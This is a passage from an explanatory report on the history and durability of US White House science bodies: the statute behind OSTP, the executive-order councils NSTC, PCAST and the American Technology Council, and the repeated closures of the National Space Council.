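That power lapsed in stages. Ford asked for it in 1975, but Congress never gave it to him, according to a paper from the Reagan administration. Jimmy Carter got it back in 1977, and it expired again in 1981. Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that legislative vetoes, such as the one that let a single chamber reject a plan, were unconstitutional. Congress then rewrote the procedure so that a plan would take effect only if both chambers passed, and the president signed, a resolution approving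 it. That version was available for about two months at the end of 1984, and no president used it.

In 1973, Congress allowed the science office to close by not acting. Under the new rule, in effect since 1984, the office stays open unless Congress passes an act to abolish it.

George W. Bush and Barack Obama both asked for the power back without success. In March 2025, a House committee approved another bill to revive it. If the power were revived under the 1984 procedure, which is still law, limits on debate would make it easier to close OSTP, but both chambers would still have to approve the closure.

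### How did Congress and Ford rebuild the office?

The House science committee opened an inquiry into the government's science organization in July 1973, the month the closure took effect. A year later, the National Academy of Sciences recommended restoring a science advisory system in the White House. Ford succeeded Nixon that August and in December asked Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to reconsider the question. Rockefeller recommended a new office. Ford could not create one through a reorganization plan, but he could have issued an executive order. The Congressional Research Service links his decision to seek legislation instead to Nixon's closure of the earlier office.

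*Creation of an Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Cannon, 1975), a package that White House aide James Cannon circulated in June 1975, included a bill that would have set up a small office with up to 15 professional staff and a first-year budget of up to $1.5 million. The president would have appointed the director without the Senate's consent. Ford's lawyers asked that the bill's opening statement about the importance of science be deleted, because courts had begun to use such statements to judge whether a president had acted reasonably.

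Olin Teague, the Democratic chairman of the House science committee, and Charles Mosher, its senior Republican, introduced a substitute that July. It required Senate confirmation of the director, described the office's duties in more detail and added a committee to survey the whole federal science effort. Some people wanted a single director and others a council of three or five members. As a compromise, the substitute let the president appoint up to four assistant directors and arrange the office as he liked. According to the White House staff summary, the purpose was to let Ford "and his successors" choose the structure. Ford's lawyers disliked the bill's "unnecessary rhetoric" but did not try to stop it, and Ford signed the act on 11 May 1976.

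The act still follows this bargain:

| Subject | What the act sets | What the president decides |
|---|---|---|
| Director | The office has a director, whom the Senate must confirm | Whom to nominate and when, and whether the director is also an assistant to the president |
| Senior staff | Up to four associate directors, also subject to confirmation | How many to appoint and what they cover |
| Advice | The director advises on science in matters such as the economy, security and health | Whether to follow the advice, and whom else to ask |
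| Research budgets | The director helps the budget office review agencies' research spending | The final amounts, with the budget director |

The second title in the first row matters because assistants to the president usually have better access to him. Congress can't require a president to grant it. The act also doesn't give the director direct authority over other agencies or the budget office.

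### Carter could have closed it

The presidency changed parties within a year of OSTP's creation, and the office's statute offered it little protection then. Carter (1977) used the renewed reorganization power to propose eliminating seven of the seventeen units in the Executive Office and changing the rest. His plan moved some of OSTP's legal duties to NSF (Federal Register, 1977). It also abolished the President's Committee on Science and Technology, the outside panel that was to carry out the survey Congress wanted. A note in the U.S. Code's *Membership of Committee* dates the panel's end to February 1978, less than two years after the act created it.

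Carter could probably have closed OSTP much as Nixon had closed OST. The 1977 version of the president's reorganisation power did not allow him to abolish a statutory programme, but he could have transferred OSTP's functions to NSF and then abolished the empty office. He kept it instead, so OSTP's survival in 1977 is better evidence that the new president wanted the office than that the statute protected it.

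GAO's *The Office Of Science And Technology Policy* (1980) describes the office Carter kept, which had about 15 professional staff and a budget of about $3 million. OSTP worked most actively with the budget office on research spending, and used temporary groups of experts that its director, Frank Press, called "mini-PSAC's". When Carter abolished the panel, OSTP became responsible for the survey Congress required, but it had not done the survey and did not intend to. Its officials told the auditors that they could not carry out such broad planning and remain effective in Carter's White House. GAO recommended that OSTP either write the report or ask Congress to drop the requirement.

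This breached what Congress had asked for, but it may have helped the office last, because a staff of 15 that spent two years on a thirteen-part survey would have had less time for the president's questions. The act could keep the survey a legal requirement, but it gave nobody in the White House a reason to want the results.

### Vacancies, rank and borrowed staff

OSTP's longest period without a confirmed director came in Donald Trump's first term. Trump took office in January 2017, and the Senate did not confirm his director, the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier, until January 2019. The office kept working in the meantime. In July 2018 OSTP and the budget office issued their usual joint memorandum telling agencies which kinds of research to favour in their next budget requests. Droegemeier did not have the title of assistant to the president, though OSTP said he ran the interagency science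 council, a job that normally goes with that title.

Most of the variation between administrations is in borrowed staff and fellows. The Congressional Research Service gives these approximate numbers:

| Administration | Borrowed staff |
|---|---|
| Clinton, near the end | 60 |
| George W. Bush, typical year | 30–40 |
| Obama, at the start | 30 |
| Obama, at the end | 70 |
| Trump, April 2019 | 33 |

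The 2019 figure is exact, and those 33 people made up more than half of OSTP's total of 58. The other figures are OSTP's own estimates, and the one for Bush covers only employees on loan from other agencies, so small differences mean little. But the number of borrowed staff roughly halved after both handovers from a Democrat to a Republican, and it hardly changed when Obama succeeded Bush. Two handovers are too few to establish a rule, but they show that OSTP can lose much of its capacity at a change of party while its legal position stays the same.

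OSTP's appropriation has followed a different pattern. After inflation, it was lowest in fiscal year 1989 and highest in fiscal year 1993, and Republican presidents signed both budgets. Under Obama, Congress made one of the sharper cuts, taking $2.1 million, or 32%, from the office for 2012. (The Energy Department took over the cost of PCAST at the same time, so the office lost somewhat less working money than that.) OSTP can also draw on a research institute that Congress created for it in the early 1990s. NSF pays for the institute, which had about 40 full-time employees in 2019 and cost $4.7 million a year, nearly as much as OSTP's own budget.

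Joe Biden raised the director's post to cabinet level in January 2021, according to press reports listed by Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia. No earlier president had given it so high a rank. His first director resigned in February 2022 after an investigation found that he had bullied staff. Despite the higher rank, the Senate-confirmed posts below it had persistent vacancies, which Blevins (2023) listed among the issues for Congress in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*. By the time AIP published its profile, *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Biden had named no associate directors and was instead using deputy directors, who did not need confirmation.

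Trump moved much faster in his second term. The Senate confirmed Michael Kratsios as director by 74 votes to 25 in March 2025. Unlike Droegemeier, Kratsios is also an assistant to the president. That September, Vought and Kratsios again issued the joint budget memorandum, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (2025). A photograph in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) shows Kratsios at a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026. In October, OSTP launched an international declaration on science in Kyoto. *Science* (White House, 2026) presents the declaration alongside a report intended to succeed Vannevar Bush's *Science: The Endless Frontier* of 1945.

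The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is still small, and its *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (2026) refers to its "small size as an agency". Its prominence has not protected the research budget. Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). An office that serves the president well may end up defending cuts that many scientists oppose.

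### Statute, usefulness or adaptability?

Luck should be given some weight before any of these explanations. At the average rate of closure in Lewis's data, 3.9% a year, about one agency in seven would last fifty years without any special advantage. A Democratic Congress also passed the 1976 act and a Republican president signed it, so OSTP began with broad support as well as a statute. Comparing two offices can't separate the effects of the two, which is the selection problem again.

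Both offices were adaptable, so adaptability does not explain very well why only OSTP lasted. Kennedy wrote in his message that OST's director would advise on whatever the president might request. The office took on new subjects through the 1960s, and Stever thought this had diluted its influence. Flexibility seems to have helped OSTP mainly because each president could change its rank, structure and staff without replacing it. Carter could ignore the survey, and Biden could leave the associate directors' posts empty, without closing the office.

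Usefulness explains more, provided there is evidence of it other than survival. The best candidate is the work on research budgets, which OSTP was doing for Carter in 1980, for Trump in 2018 with no confirmed director, and for Trump again in 2025. This work recurs every year, and the budget office wants help with it whichever party is in power. OSTP also spent most of its first fourteen years without the part of the old system that had angered Nixon most, a panel of outside scientists who advised the president directly, as PSAC had. Carter abolished the President's Committee, and no president revived a panel like PSAC until George H. W. Bush created PCAST in 1990.

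The statute explains better than usefulness why OSTP continued to exist in law in 2017 and 2018, when Trump seems to have had little use for a director. He could leave the post empty, but closing the office would have required a vote in both chambers, and the post still existed when he decided to fill it. PSAC had no such protection and ended when Nixon stopped appointing members.

Even so, none of these episodes shows the act stopping a president determined to close OSTP, the way a court stopped Nixon from closing the Office of Economic Opportunity. The statute's clearest effect has been to keep the office in existence when presidents neglect it. It has had much less influence over how well the office does. Under the same act, Trump left the director's post empty for two years in his first term and filled it within ten weeks in his second.

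## Can a body last on an executive order alone?

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) has rested on one executive order since November 1993, through five changes of party in the White House. Few bodies have survived as well. Presidents have ended the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and created it again several times since 1990, and the American Technology Council lasted less than four years. Executive orders created all three, so their legal basis can't explain why they fared so differently.

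### Which orders do presidents revoke?

Presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders in place. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013 to find out what makes an order last. She used survival analysis, as Lewis did for agencies, with one observation per order per year. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript, also counts changes short of revocation. Of the orders that presidents issued between 1949 and 2013, they or their successors revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, and left about half untouched.

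Thrower's theory is that an order's chances depend partly on how it began. A president who faces a hostile Congress tends to write a more moderate order, which gives a successor less to object to. An order based on a recent law also has a firmer footing. Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, an anonymous set of study notes and so a weak source, gives these effect sizes:

| Condition | Hazard of revocation multiplied by |
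|---|---|
| President signed the order under divided government | 0.80 |
| Order rests on recent statutory authority | 0.70 |
| Order concerns foreign policy | 0.76 |

The notes also list a president from the opposing party as raising the risk, but give no figure.

These effects are modest. Suppose the president who created the National Battery Council faced an opposition Congress and relied on a recent energy law. Together, these two factors would multiply the order's annual chance of revocation by 0.56 (0.80 × 0.70). If an ordinary order had a 2% chance of revocation each year, its chance over eight years would be 15%, and the battery council's would be about 9%.

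Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rechecked Thrower's data and found errors, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. Correcting them changed the results little, but the main effects could turn positive, negative or insignificant depending on which other variables the model included. Disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one in office was the most consistent predictor of revocation. The data also include an outlier from 1986, when Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations Thrower recorded. His White House called them "obsolete or inactive", which suggests that an order can stay in force long after people stop using it.

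Lowande and Poznansky then asked a simpler question: did a president revoke the order in the next presidential term? They also separated orders whose results are hard to undo, such as the sale of public land, from those that a successor can easily reverse. Councils, task forces and advisory commissions mostly fall in the second group, because they ask existing officials to meet or unpaid outsiders to write recommendations. For easily reversed orders, the coefficients in the version without control variables imply these shares revoked in the next term:

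| Government when the president signed | Government in the next term | Same party keeps the presidency | Other party wins it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | Unified | 8% | 28% |
| Unified | Divided | 15% | 19% |
| Divided | Unified | 13% | 20% |
| Divided | Divided | 17% | 15% |

A change of party mattered most when the president had a friendly Congress both times. When government was divided both times, it made little difference. Only a handful of handovers stand behind each share, and the largest gap shrinks once the model accounts for war, inflation and other conditions. (The odds of revocation are then 2.3 times as high after a change of party, rather than 4.3 times.)

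Congress still seems to matter to bodies that a president can close alone. One reason, according to *Between Two Fires*, is that Congress can respond to an unwelcome order by cutting funding or holding hearings. Lewis's finding that unified government endangers agencies may therefore apply to White House councils after all.

Other evidence gives less support to the idea that new presidents quickly reverse the other party's orders. George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) found that nine presidents reversed three or fewer orders in their first 30 days, and Obama reversed the most, with eight. The average number of reversals per year hardly differed after a change of party. But yearly counts could obscure a partisan pattern, because mass reversals like Reagan's can come at any time.

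Joe Biden moved faster than any of these presidents, revoking 31 of Trump's 220 orders within about three weeks, according to *Why Revoking Trump's Executive Orders Isn't Enough To Undo Their Effects* (2021). One of the revoked orders had created the 1776 Commission, a panel to promote "patriotic education". The article quotes Thrower on the orders that presidents keep: "If something gives presidents power, they'd generally like to hold on to it." A council that helps any president direct the departments is more likely to give presidents that kind of power than a panel with a partisan message.

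The revocation of an order is also a poor guide to whether a council has ended. Presidents have revoked PCAST's orders and replaced them the same day. The American Technology Council ended on a date set in Trump's order, so no revocation was needed.

### What happens if a president does nothing?

The three councils differ most clearly in what happens if a president ignores them.

| Body | If the president does nothing | Why |
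|---|---|---|
| NSTC | It continues | Clinton's order has no end date |
| PCAST | It ends | Advisory committees expire after two years |
| American Technology Council | It ended on 20 January 2021 | Its order contained a sunset clause |

PCAST's expiry rule comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on panels that give the government outside advice. A committee that a president creates under the act ends after two years unless the president renews it. Committees made up entirely of federal officials are exempt, so the NSTC needs no renewal.

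The two-year limit on advisory committees can have little effect in practice. Trump created the present PCAST on 23 January 2025, so it would have expired on 23 January 2027. In September 2025, his order *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (White House, 2025) extended PCAST and 21 others until 30 September 2027. Sixteen of the 22 committees date back to orders or proclamations by Democratic presidents. Two of them advise on national monuments that Biden proclaimed on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office.

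Another committee on the list, which advises on telecommunications and national security, began in 1982 (Friedman, 2025, *Trump executive order renews efforts under national security advisory committee*) and has lasted through six changes of party in the White House. The list includes only committees that Trump chose to keep, so it can't be used to count those he let expire. But this committee's history shows that an advisory panel can last for decades on an executive order if presidents keep renewing it. New presidents could have renewed PCAST in the same way, but they have usually preferred to start again.

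### How the NSTC has lasted

Clinton signed the executive order creating the NSTC on 23 November 1993. He made himself chairman and filled the council with department heads and White House advisers. Their job included fitting the agencies' programmes to the president's goals and recommending research budgets. Earlier presidents had also used councils to coordinate the science agencies, one from Eisenhower to Nixon and another from Ford to George H. W. Bush.

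In 2019, the Congressional Research Service still cited Clinton's order as the NSTC's legal basis. Trump's January 2025 order on PCAST, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the new panel to respond to requests from the NSTC, which implies that the council already existed. This is a better record than Lowande and Poznansky's figures would suggest. Clinton signed his order when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, and such orders were the most vulnerable when the other party later won full control.

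Every president since Clinton has found work for the council:

- **George W. Bush:** Congress put the council in charge of coordinating nanotechnology research and gave it duties on oceans and human health. When a later law required a council on innovation and competitiveness, Bush gave that role to an NSTC committee in 2008 instead of creating a new body.
- **Obama:** Congress added ocean acidification, and told the OSTP director to set up NSTC committees on science education and advanced manufacturing.
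- **Trump, first term:** The council had six main committees and a select committee on AI. One of the six, on making federal research more efficient, was new.
- **Biden:** A week after taking office, he told the OSTP director to form an NSTC task force on scientific integrity.
- **Trump, second term:** The new PCAST order gives the council a continuing role as a recipient of outside advice.

Most of the NSTC's work takes place well below cabinet level. The Congressional Research Service found that the council rarely met with the president or cabinet members present. OSTP staff and officials on loan did the work with lower-ranking agency staff, and some experts thought the council had too little authority over the agencies. The NSTC can therefore be active even if the president pays it no attention.

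This arrangement also costs a new president very little, because the council has no appropriation of its own. From 2010 to 2017, agencies contributed about $12 million to $18 million a year for programmes that several of them shared, and lent the council 5 to 21 people. Their contributions rose from $17.4 million to $18.4 million in the fiscal year that included the handover from Obama to Trump.

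The council has continued to operate without the official who is supposed to run it. Clinton's order gives that job to the assistant to the president for science and technology, a post that George W. Bush left empty. Droegemeier, Trump's first OSTP director, ran the council without that title too, even though the order does not list the OSTP director as a member. As a permanent office, OSTP could fill a gap that might have stopped a council with no supporting staff.

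### How often has PCAST started again?

Six presidents have signed seven orders creating versions of PCAST. (Clinton's was called a committee rather than a council.)

| President | Date of order | Time after taking office |
|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | January 1990 | 12 months |
| Clinton | November 1993 | 10 months |
| George W. Bush | Autumn 2001 | 8 months |
| Obama | April 2010 | 15 months |
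| Trump, first term | October 2019 | 33 months |
| Biden | 27 January 2021 | 1 week |
| Trump, second term | 23 January 2025 | 3 days |

The last two orders came much faster than the others, but a quick order does not mean members are appointed quickly. Biden named his members during 2021, while Trump took fourteen months to name anyone in his second term. In his first term, Trump extended Obama's order but appointed nobody to the council for at least 28 months. In May 2019, OSTP was still telling the Congressional Research Service that it would announce members "shortly".

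The Energy Department spent $751,000 on PCAST in 2015 but set aside only $25,000 for 2019, by which time the council was dormant.

The latest handover was abrupt. On 10 January 2025, Biden's council was due to consider a report on using social science in policymaking, according to PCAST's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Agenda* (2025). Thirteen days later, Trump revoked the executive order that established the council and signed one establishing his own.

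The two councils have almost no members in common. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024) lists 28 members under Biden, including the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Saul Perlmutter. The White House named 13 people in March 2026, and only Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, appears on both lists.

The members' backgrounds have also changed. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found that eight of the fifteen people who served in Trump's first term were university scientists and only two were chief executives. Other presidents had chosen a similar mix. The 2026 list has one university scientist, the physicist John Martinis, and nearly everyone else is a current or former chief executive of a technology company. At least nine are billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science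 panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. The council can have up to 24 members and the White House promised more appointments, so the balance could still shift.

Trump also changed what the council works on. *Trump signals AI focus for science advisory council* (Harvey, 2025) reported that climate science would give way to AI and cryptocurrency. One of the two co-chairs is the president's special adviser on those subjects. A later president who did not want to fill that job would have to amend the order or write another one.

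### Is a new PCAST the same body?

There is a reasonable case that PCAST is still the same council, even though it has been closed and re-created. Its name has barely changed in 36 years, and each version has brought in volunteers from outside government to advise the president on science. Its legal duties also carry over. Laws from 1991 and 2003 require outside advisory panels on high-performance computing and nanotechnology, and both Obama's order and Trump's current one assign PCAST to serve as both panels. The Energy Department still funds the council.

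It also matters how long a council goes without members and what happens to its work. Nearly all of PCAST's members left in 2025, and for fourteen months nobody carried on their work. A researcher who had spent 2024 preparing a study for the council would have had no one to send it to. Over Trump's two terms so far, the council has been without members for at least 42 months.

The White House overstated the first view in its March 2026 announcement by claiming that every president since Franklin Roosevelt has established his own PCAST. Carter abolished his panel and did not replace it.

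The second view is better for anyone who cares about a particular council's membership, projects or independence. Presidents of both parties now expect to have a panel called PCAST, and each feels free to replace everyone on it. By the measures used for the National Battery Council, PCAST's name and function have lasted, but its legal existence, activity and capacity have all been interrupted.

The practice may even have lasted because each president starts again. Nixon inherited PSAC from earlier presidents and came to distrust it. A president who can choose every member of PCAST has less reason to get rid of it. If so, PCAST has lasted in the White House partly because it lacks the continuity that made PSAC independent.

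### Why did the American Technology Council end?

Trump created the American Technology Council on 28 April 2017 to set a common direction for the government's own information technology. Federal Register's *Establishment of the American Technology Council* (2017) lists 19 members:

- the president, as chairman, and the vice president
- the secretaries of defense, commerce and homeland security, and the director of national intelligence
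- the heads of the budget office, OSTP and the General Services Administration, which buys and manages much of what the government uses
- five of the president's own advisers
- four technology officials: the chief technology officer, the chief information officer, and the heads of the US Digital Service and the Technology Transformation Service
- the council's director

The council had very senior members but little power of its own. Trump's order gave it no money and encouraged agencies to cooperate without requiring them to. The order also kept the council away from national security systems and left the budget office's authority over agencies intact.

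The council depended heavily on a few people close to Trump. His son-in-law, Jared Kushner, had a seat and also led the White House Office of American Innovation, which had much the same task. FedScoop's *President Trump creates modernization-focused American Technology Council* (2017) noted the overlap and cited a report that another White House aide, Chris Liddell, would be the director. In August, two posts that carried seats on the council, chief technology officer and OSTP director, were still vacant.

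Its first meetings took place in June 2017. According to the White House's account, *The American Technology Council Summit to Modernize Government Services*, 18 chief executives and three university presidents attended. They split into groups to discuss cloud computing, replacing old systems, procurement and using large datasets to reduce fraud. A second round covered recruitment and partnerships with universities. Trump then led a discussion with the whole group.

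Two months later Trump disbanded two councils of business leaders, the Strategy and Policy Forum and the Manufacturing Council, amid anger at his response to the violence around a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville. Nextgov's *Why the American Technology Council Stands As Others Disband* (2017) explains that the technology council carried on because its members were officials. The executives who came in June were guests, so although some seemed likely to decline the next invitation, they had no seats to resign. Having officials as members therefore protected the council from the scandal that ended the other two, but it did not help the council outlast Trump.

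The clearest result of the council's work is a report to the president on modernizing federal information technology, published in December 2017. Its wider influence is hard to separate from other efforts. Days before Trump created the council, members of the House had reintroduced a bill to let agencies spend their technology savings on further modernization. It became law the same month the report was published. The budget office, the General Services Administration and the US Digital Service were all working on federal technology before the council existed and could continue without it.

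Section 8 of the order ended the council on 20 January 2021, the day the next presidential term began. The date would have applied even if Trump had won the 2020 election, so the ending is not evidence that Biden rejected the council, but he would have had to create a new one if he wanted it. Kuipers and colleagues found that agencies with sunset clauses were more likely to end, and this clause took effect on the day the council's sponsors lost the power to extend it. PCAST is currently due to expire in September 2027, in the middle of a term, when the president who chose its members will still be in office to renew it.

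### What did the lasting bodies have in common?

The president chaired both the NSTC and the American Technology Council, officials filled their seats, and neither had its own appropriation, so these features can't explain why only one of them lasted. Having officials as members does make a handover easier, because a new president fills much of the council by appointing a cabinet. PCAST's seats stay empty until the White House chooses people to fill them.

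Having no end date helped the NSTC, but bodies with end dates can also last. PCAST has faced expiry every two years and has repeatedly returned, and the telecommunications committee has needed renewal since 1982.

One feature that the NSTC and PCAST shared, and the technology council lacked, was support from a permanent office. OSTP runs the NSTC and provides a base for PCAST's staff, and because OSTP was established by statute, it remains when a new president arrives. The technology council instead had a director chosen by Trump and a group of his personal advisers.

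The other was work that Congress had assigned by law. A president who abolished the NSTC would have to find someone else to coordinate nanotechnology research, and a president without PCAST would need another panel to advise on it. Congress assigned no such work to the technology council.

The permanent office probably matters more than the duties Congress assigned. Congress did not give the NSTC its nanotechnology duties until 2003, so they can't be why the council survived the change from Clinton to George W. Bush in 2001. By then OSTP had been running it for seven years. Congress may also have chosen the NSTC for these duties because it already seemed likely to last.

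The NSTC was also more useful to any president than the technology council, although usefulness is harder to observe. Research budgets span several departments every year under both parties, and the NSTC is the only White House body whose job is to align them. The technology council's subject was just as permanent, but several older offices already covered it. A president who lost the NSTC would have to build a replacement, but Biden could do without the technology council because he would still have a chief information officer.

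The NSTC's executive order has never had the force of a statute, but statutes establish the office that runs the council and many of the council's tasks. The NSTC's long life is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a body can last on an executive order alone.

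## Why has the National Space Council closed three times?

Congress has created a White House space council by statute twice, in 1958 and 1988, and presidents have closed the council three times, in 1973, 1993 and 2025. In 1993 and 2025, they left the statute in place but stopped using the council. Each time, the president had other advisers on space and lost little by closing the council.

The council's main purpose was to align NASA's civilian programme with the separate space programmes of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Commercial space became a third area to coordinate in the 1980s.

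### The council Eisenhower didn't want

Eisenhower's 1958 proposal for NASA included no coordinating body. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, wanted a strong policy board, which Eisenhower thought would interfere with how he ran the White House. According to The Space Review's *A new space council?*, Eisenhower accepted the board after Johnson suggested that the president should chair it and decide what it did. The resulting National Aeronautics and Space Council had nine members, three of them from outside government.

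Eisenhower barely used the space council. He took space questions to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence and foreign policy. The Space Review's *Is creating a National Space Council the best choice?* describes how he invited NASA's administrator to those sessions and declared them meetings of the space council too. In 1960 he asked Congress to abolish the space council, arguing that a single civilian and military programme was "unattainable". NASA and the House agreed. Johnson blocked the change in the Senate, saying the next president "could well have different views".

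This is the one time the statute clearly protected a space council from a president who wanted to abolish it, and Johnson was soon proved right. Kennedy made Johnson, his vice president, chairman of the council. In April 1961, after the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, Kennedy asked him to survey where the United States stood in space. The council had one employee, who did not help write the memorandum that recommended a Moon landing. NASA and Defense Department staff wrote it, so the council's greatest success owed more to its chairman than to its organization.

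Kennedy never relied on the council as heavily again. He preferred to ask Wiesner, his science adviser, or NASA's administrator, James Webb, who disliked having a council between himself and the president. In 1962 the council's staff tried to write a national space policy but gave up when Webb opposed it. Hubert Humphrey, who became chairman in 1965, had shown little interest in space, and by early 1969 the council had no dedicated staff.

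Nixon made some effort to revive the council. In June 1969 he appointed the astronaut Bill Anders as executive secretary, and Anders and a small staff took part in the decision to build the space shuttle. But the council's members never met under Nixon, and the budget office and the science office usually had more influence. Nixon abolished the council in his 1973 reorganization, telling Congress that the "basic policy issues" in space had been resolved.

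The House Government Operations Committee accepted that a president "cannot be compelled to utilize a policymaking and advisory apparatus" against his wishes. Congress did not delete the council's section of the 1958 act until 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Space Council* (2016).

### How Congress forced a second council

In 1982, Ronald Reagan moved space policy from the Office of Science and Technology Policy to SIG(Space), a committee under the National Security Council. Critics in Congress and the space industry found it slow and secretive. Its members were mostly deputies who could not commit their departments. Congress also could not make the national security adviser testify, because the Senate does not confirm that post. Dissatisfaction grew after the 1986 Challenger disaster, when the White House took months to agree on a response.

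In 1986, Congress put a new space council into NASA's authorization bill. Reagan's staff called the council an "unnecessary bureaucracy", and he vetoed the bill in November. He said the council would be an "unacceptable interference" with his freedom to organize his own office and would duplicate SIG(Space) and two other groups (White House, 1986). He also objected to provisions on shuttle launches and on buying American goods, but the council was the only provision he said compelled him to reject the bill.

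Congress dropped the idea in 1987 and tried again in 1988 with a much shorter text. On 20 October the White House still threatened a veto in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (1988). Reagan signed the bill four weeks later, after learning that George H. W. Bush, who had just won the election, wanted a council. The law took effect on 1 February 1989, so Reagan never had to work with the council.

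The new law left far more to the president than the old one:

| | 1958 act | 1988 act |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | President (vice president from 1961) | Vice president |
| Members | Listed in the act | President decides |
| Duties | Advise the president on coordinating space work, including between NASA and the Defense Department | President decides |
| Staff | An executive secretary, who could hire others | Up to seven, under an executive secretary whom the president appoints |

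*Public Law 100-685* (U.S. Congress, 1988) establishes the council in three short paragraphs that don't require it to meet or give it any money. The act that established OSTP is far more detailed.

Congress had to drop most of the details about the council to get a president's signature. Those details might not have helped much, since the 1958 act included them and the first council was still inactive for years. In 1961 Congress also made the council's work optional by amending that act to have it advise the president "as he may request".

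### Busy and unpopular

Bush's council, chaired by Vice President Dan Quayle, was much more active than its predecessor. In its first four months it helped rescue Landsat, a satellite programme that was running out of money, and an experimental aircraft that its funding agencies wanted to drop. Its staff then became the main force behind the Space Exploration Initiative, Bush's July 1989 plan to return to the Moon and go on to Mars.

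NASA estimated that the plan would cost $400 billion to $500 billion over three decades, and Congress never funded it. The council's staff blamed NASA for a poor response and looked for cheaper options. They set up outside reviews of the agency's work and eventually persuaded Bush to replace its administrator, Richard Truly. NASA's leaders thought the council was trying to take over the civilian programme. Members of Congress who had demanded a council began to see it as a way of moving power from Congress and NASA to the White House, according to *National Space Council* (Vedda, 2016).

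The council also had trouble with its staff. Vedda writes that all but two were on loan from space agencies and brought the agencies' disputes with them, though The Space Review's account of the same council gives a higher number of permanent posts. Borrowed staff make OSTP flexible, but they seem to have made this council quarrelsome, perhaps because they came from the agencies whose disputes it was supposed to settle.

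Congress passed three more laws on the council in 1990. One authorized $1.2 million for its work that year. Another ordered it to set up an advisory group of people who used space services, but the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the council did so.

Bill Clinton had promised to cut the White House staff by a quarter, and the council stopped working soon after he took office in January 1993. He was able to close it without abolishing it, by leaving its posts empty. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) took over civilian space policy, and that November Clinton's order creating the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) gave it oversight of the space council's duties. Congress never repealed the 1988 law, and Bush's executive order stayed in force until 2017, so the space council continued to exist legally for 24 years without members or staff.

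### Two decades of failed revivals

The 1988 law meant that any president could restart the council without asking Congress. Several groups tried to persuade one to do so.

- **1994:** The House science committee deleted a clause that would have repealed the council's authority, praised the council as "an effective mechanism" and urged Clinton to restore it. He did not.
- **2001:** A commission on military space, led by Donald Rumsfeld, recommended going back to Reagan's SIG(Space) model. Some of its members reportedly thought the council had been too bureaucratic.
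- **2004:** A presidential commission on space exploration proposed a narrower steering council. The Space Review correctly predicted that George W. Bush would ignore the idea.
- **2008:** A commission on national security space recommended reviving the council with the national security adviser in the chair. A Senate bill would have told the president to appoint members, but the version that became law mentioned the council only as one option.

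Of the presidents who did not revive the council, Barack Obama came closest to doing so. During his 2008 campaign, he promised to re-establish it and have it report directly to him. His science adviser, John Holdren, told the Senate in February 2009, "I have no doubt that it is going to happen." Obama did not re-establish the council because the government's space organizations, especially the military and intelligence ones, opposed it and his transition team wanted a smaller White House staff. The administration later said that the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had together met the intent of the promise.

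The record of those two offices is mixed. Under George W. Bush, an NSC committee began reviewing national space policy in June 2002 and did not produce a new one until August 2006. More than 20 people attended some of its weekly meetings. Much the same structure under Obama produced a space policy in less than 18 months, but it did not finish a space transportation policy until November 2013 and never completed one on commercial satellite imagery. These delays gave supporters of a council a reasonable argument, though Quayle's council had not shown that it could get the military and civilian agencies to agree any faster.

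### Trump revives the council, then closes it

Donald Trump revived the council on 30 June 2017. The *Presidential Executive Order Reviving National Space Council* replaced Bush's 1989 order and required a yearly report on space policy. Vice President Mike Pence chaired eight meetings, and the administration issued seven space policy directives during Trump's first term.

Joe Biden kept the Space Council, though in early 2021 some observers expected him to drop it because a White House memorandum seemed to give space policy to the National Security Council. NASA Watch's *Is The National Space Council Going Away?* quoted one expert who said it was "not quite clear" what the memorandum meant for the Space Council. On 1 December 2021, the day Vice President Kamala Harris chaired her first Space Council meeting, Biden signed Executive Order 14056, which cited the 1988 law, added five members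 and let the council make budget recommendations.

The council met only three times under Harris, according to The Washington Times (2025). *OSTP taking on space policy coordination work* (Foust, 2026) dates the third meeting to 20 December 2023, so the council did not meet in the last thirteen months of Biden's term.

By February 2025, Trump was rumoured to be planning to close the National Space Council. Christopher Stone, a space expert at a defence think tank, told The Washington Times that the government already had the policies it needed and should carry them out. The newspaper also suggested that Elon Musk, who was leading Trump's cost-cutting campaign, might see the council as a target.

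Reports then began to suggest the opposite. On 24 April, Trump said he had "proudly reestablished" the council in his first term. *The National Space Council Is Not Dead* (Cowing, 2025) quotes a May Politico report that he would keep the council, in which an anonymous White House official said it was hiring staff. However, the specialist news site SpacePolicyOnline said in *A Second Trump National Space Council Would Be Busy* that it could not confirm that Trump had made a final decision.

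On 18 December 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order. The White House's *Executive Order 14369* (2025) sets goals such as returning Americans to the Moon by 2028. It ends the council's role in a single sentence, without giving a reason. It puts the president's science adviser in charge of carrying out the goals and gives the national security adviser the work on a space security strategy.

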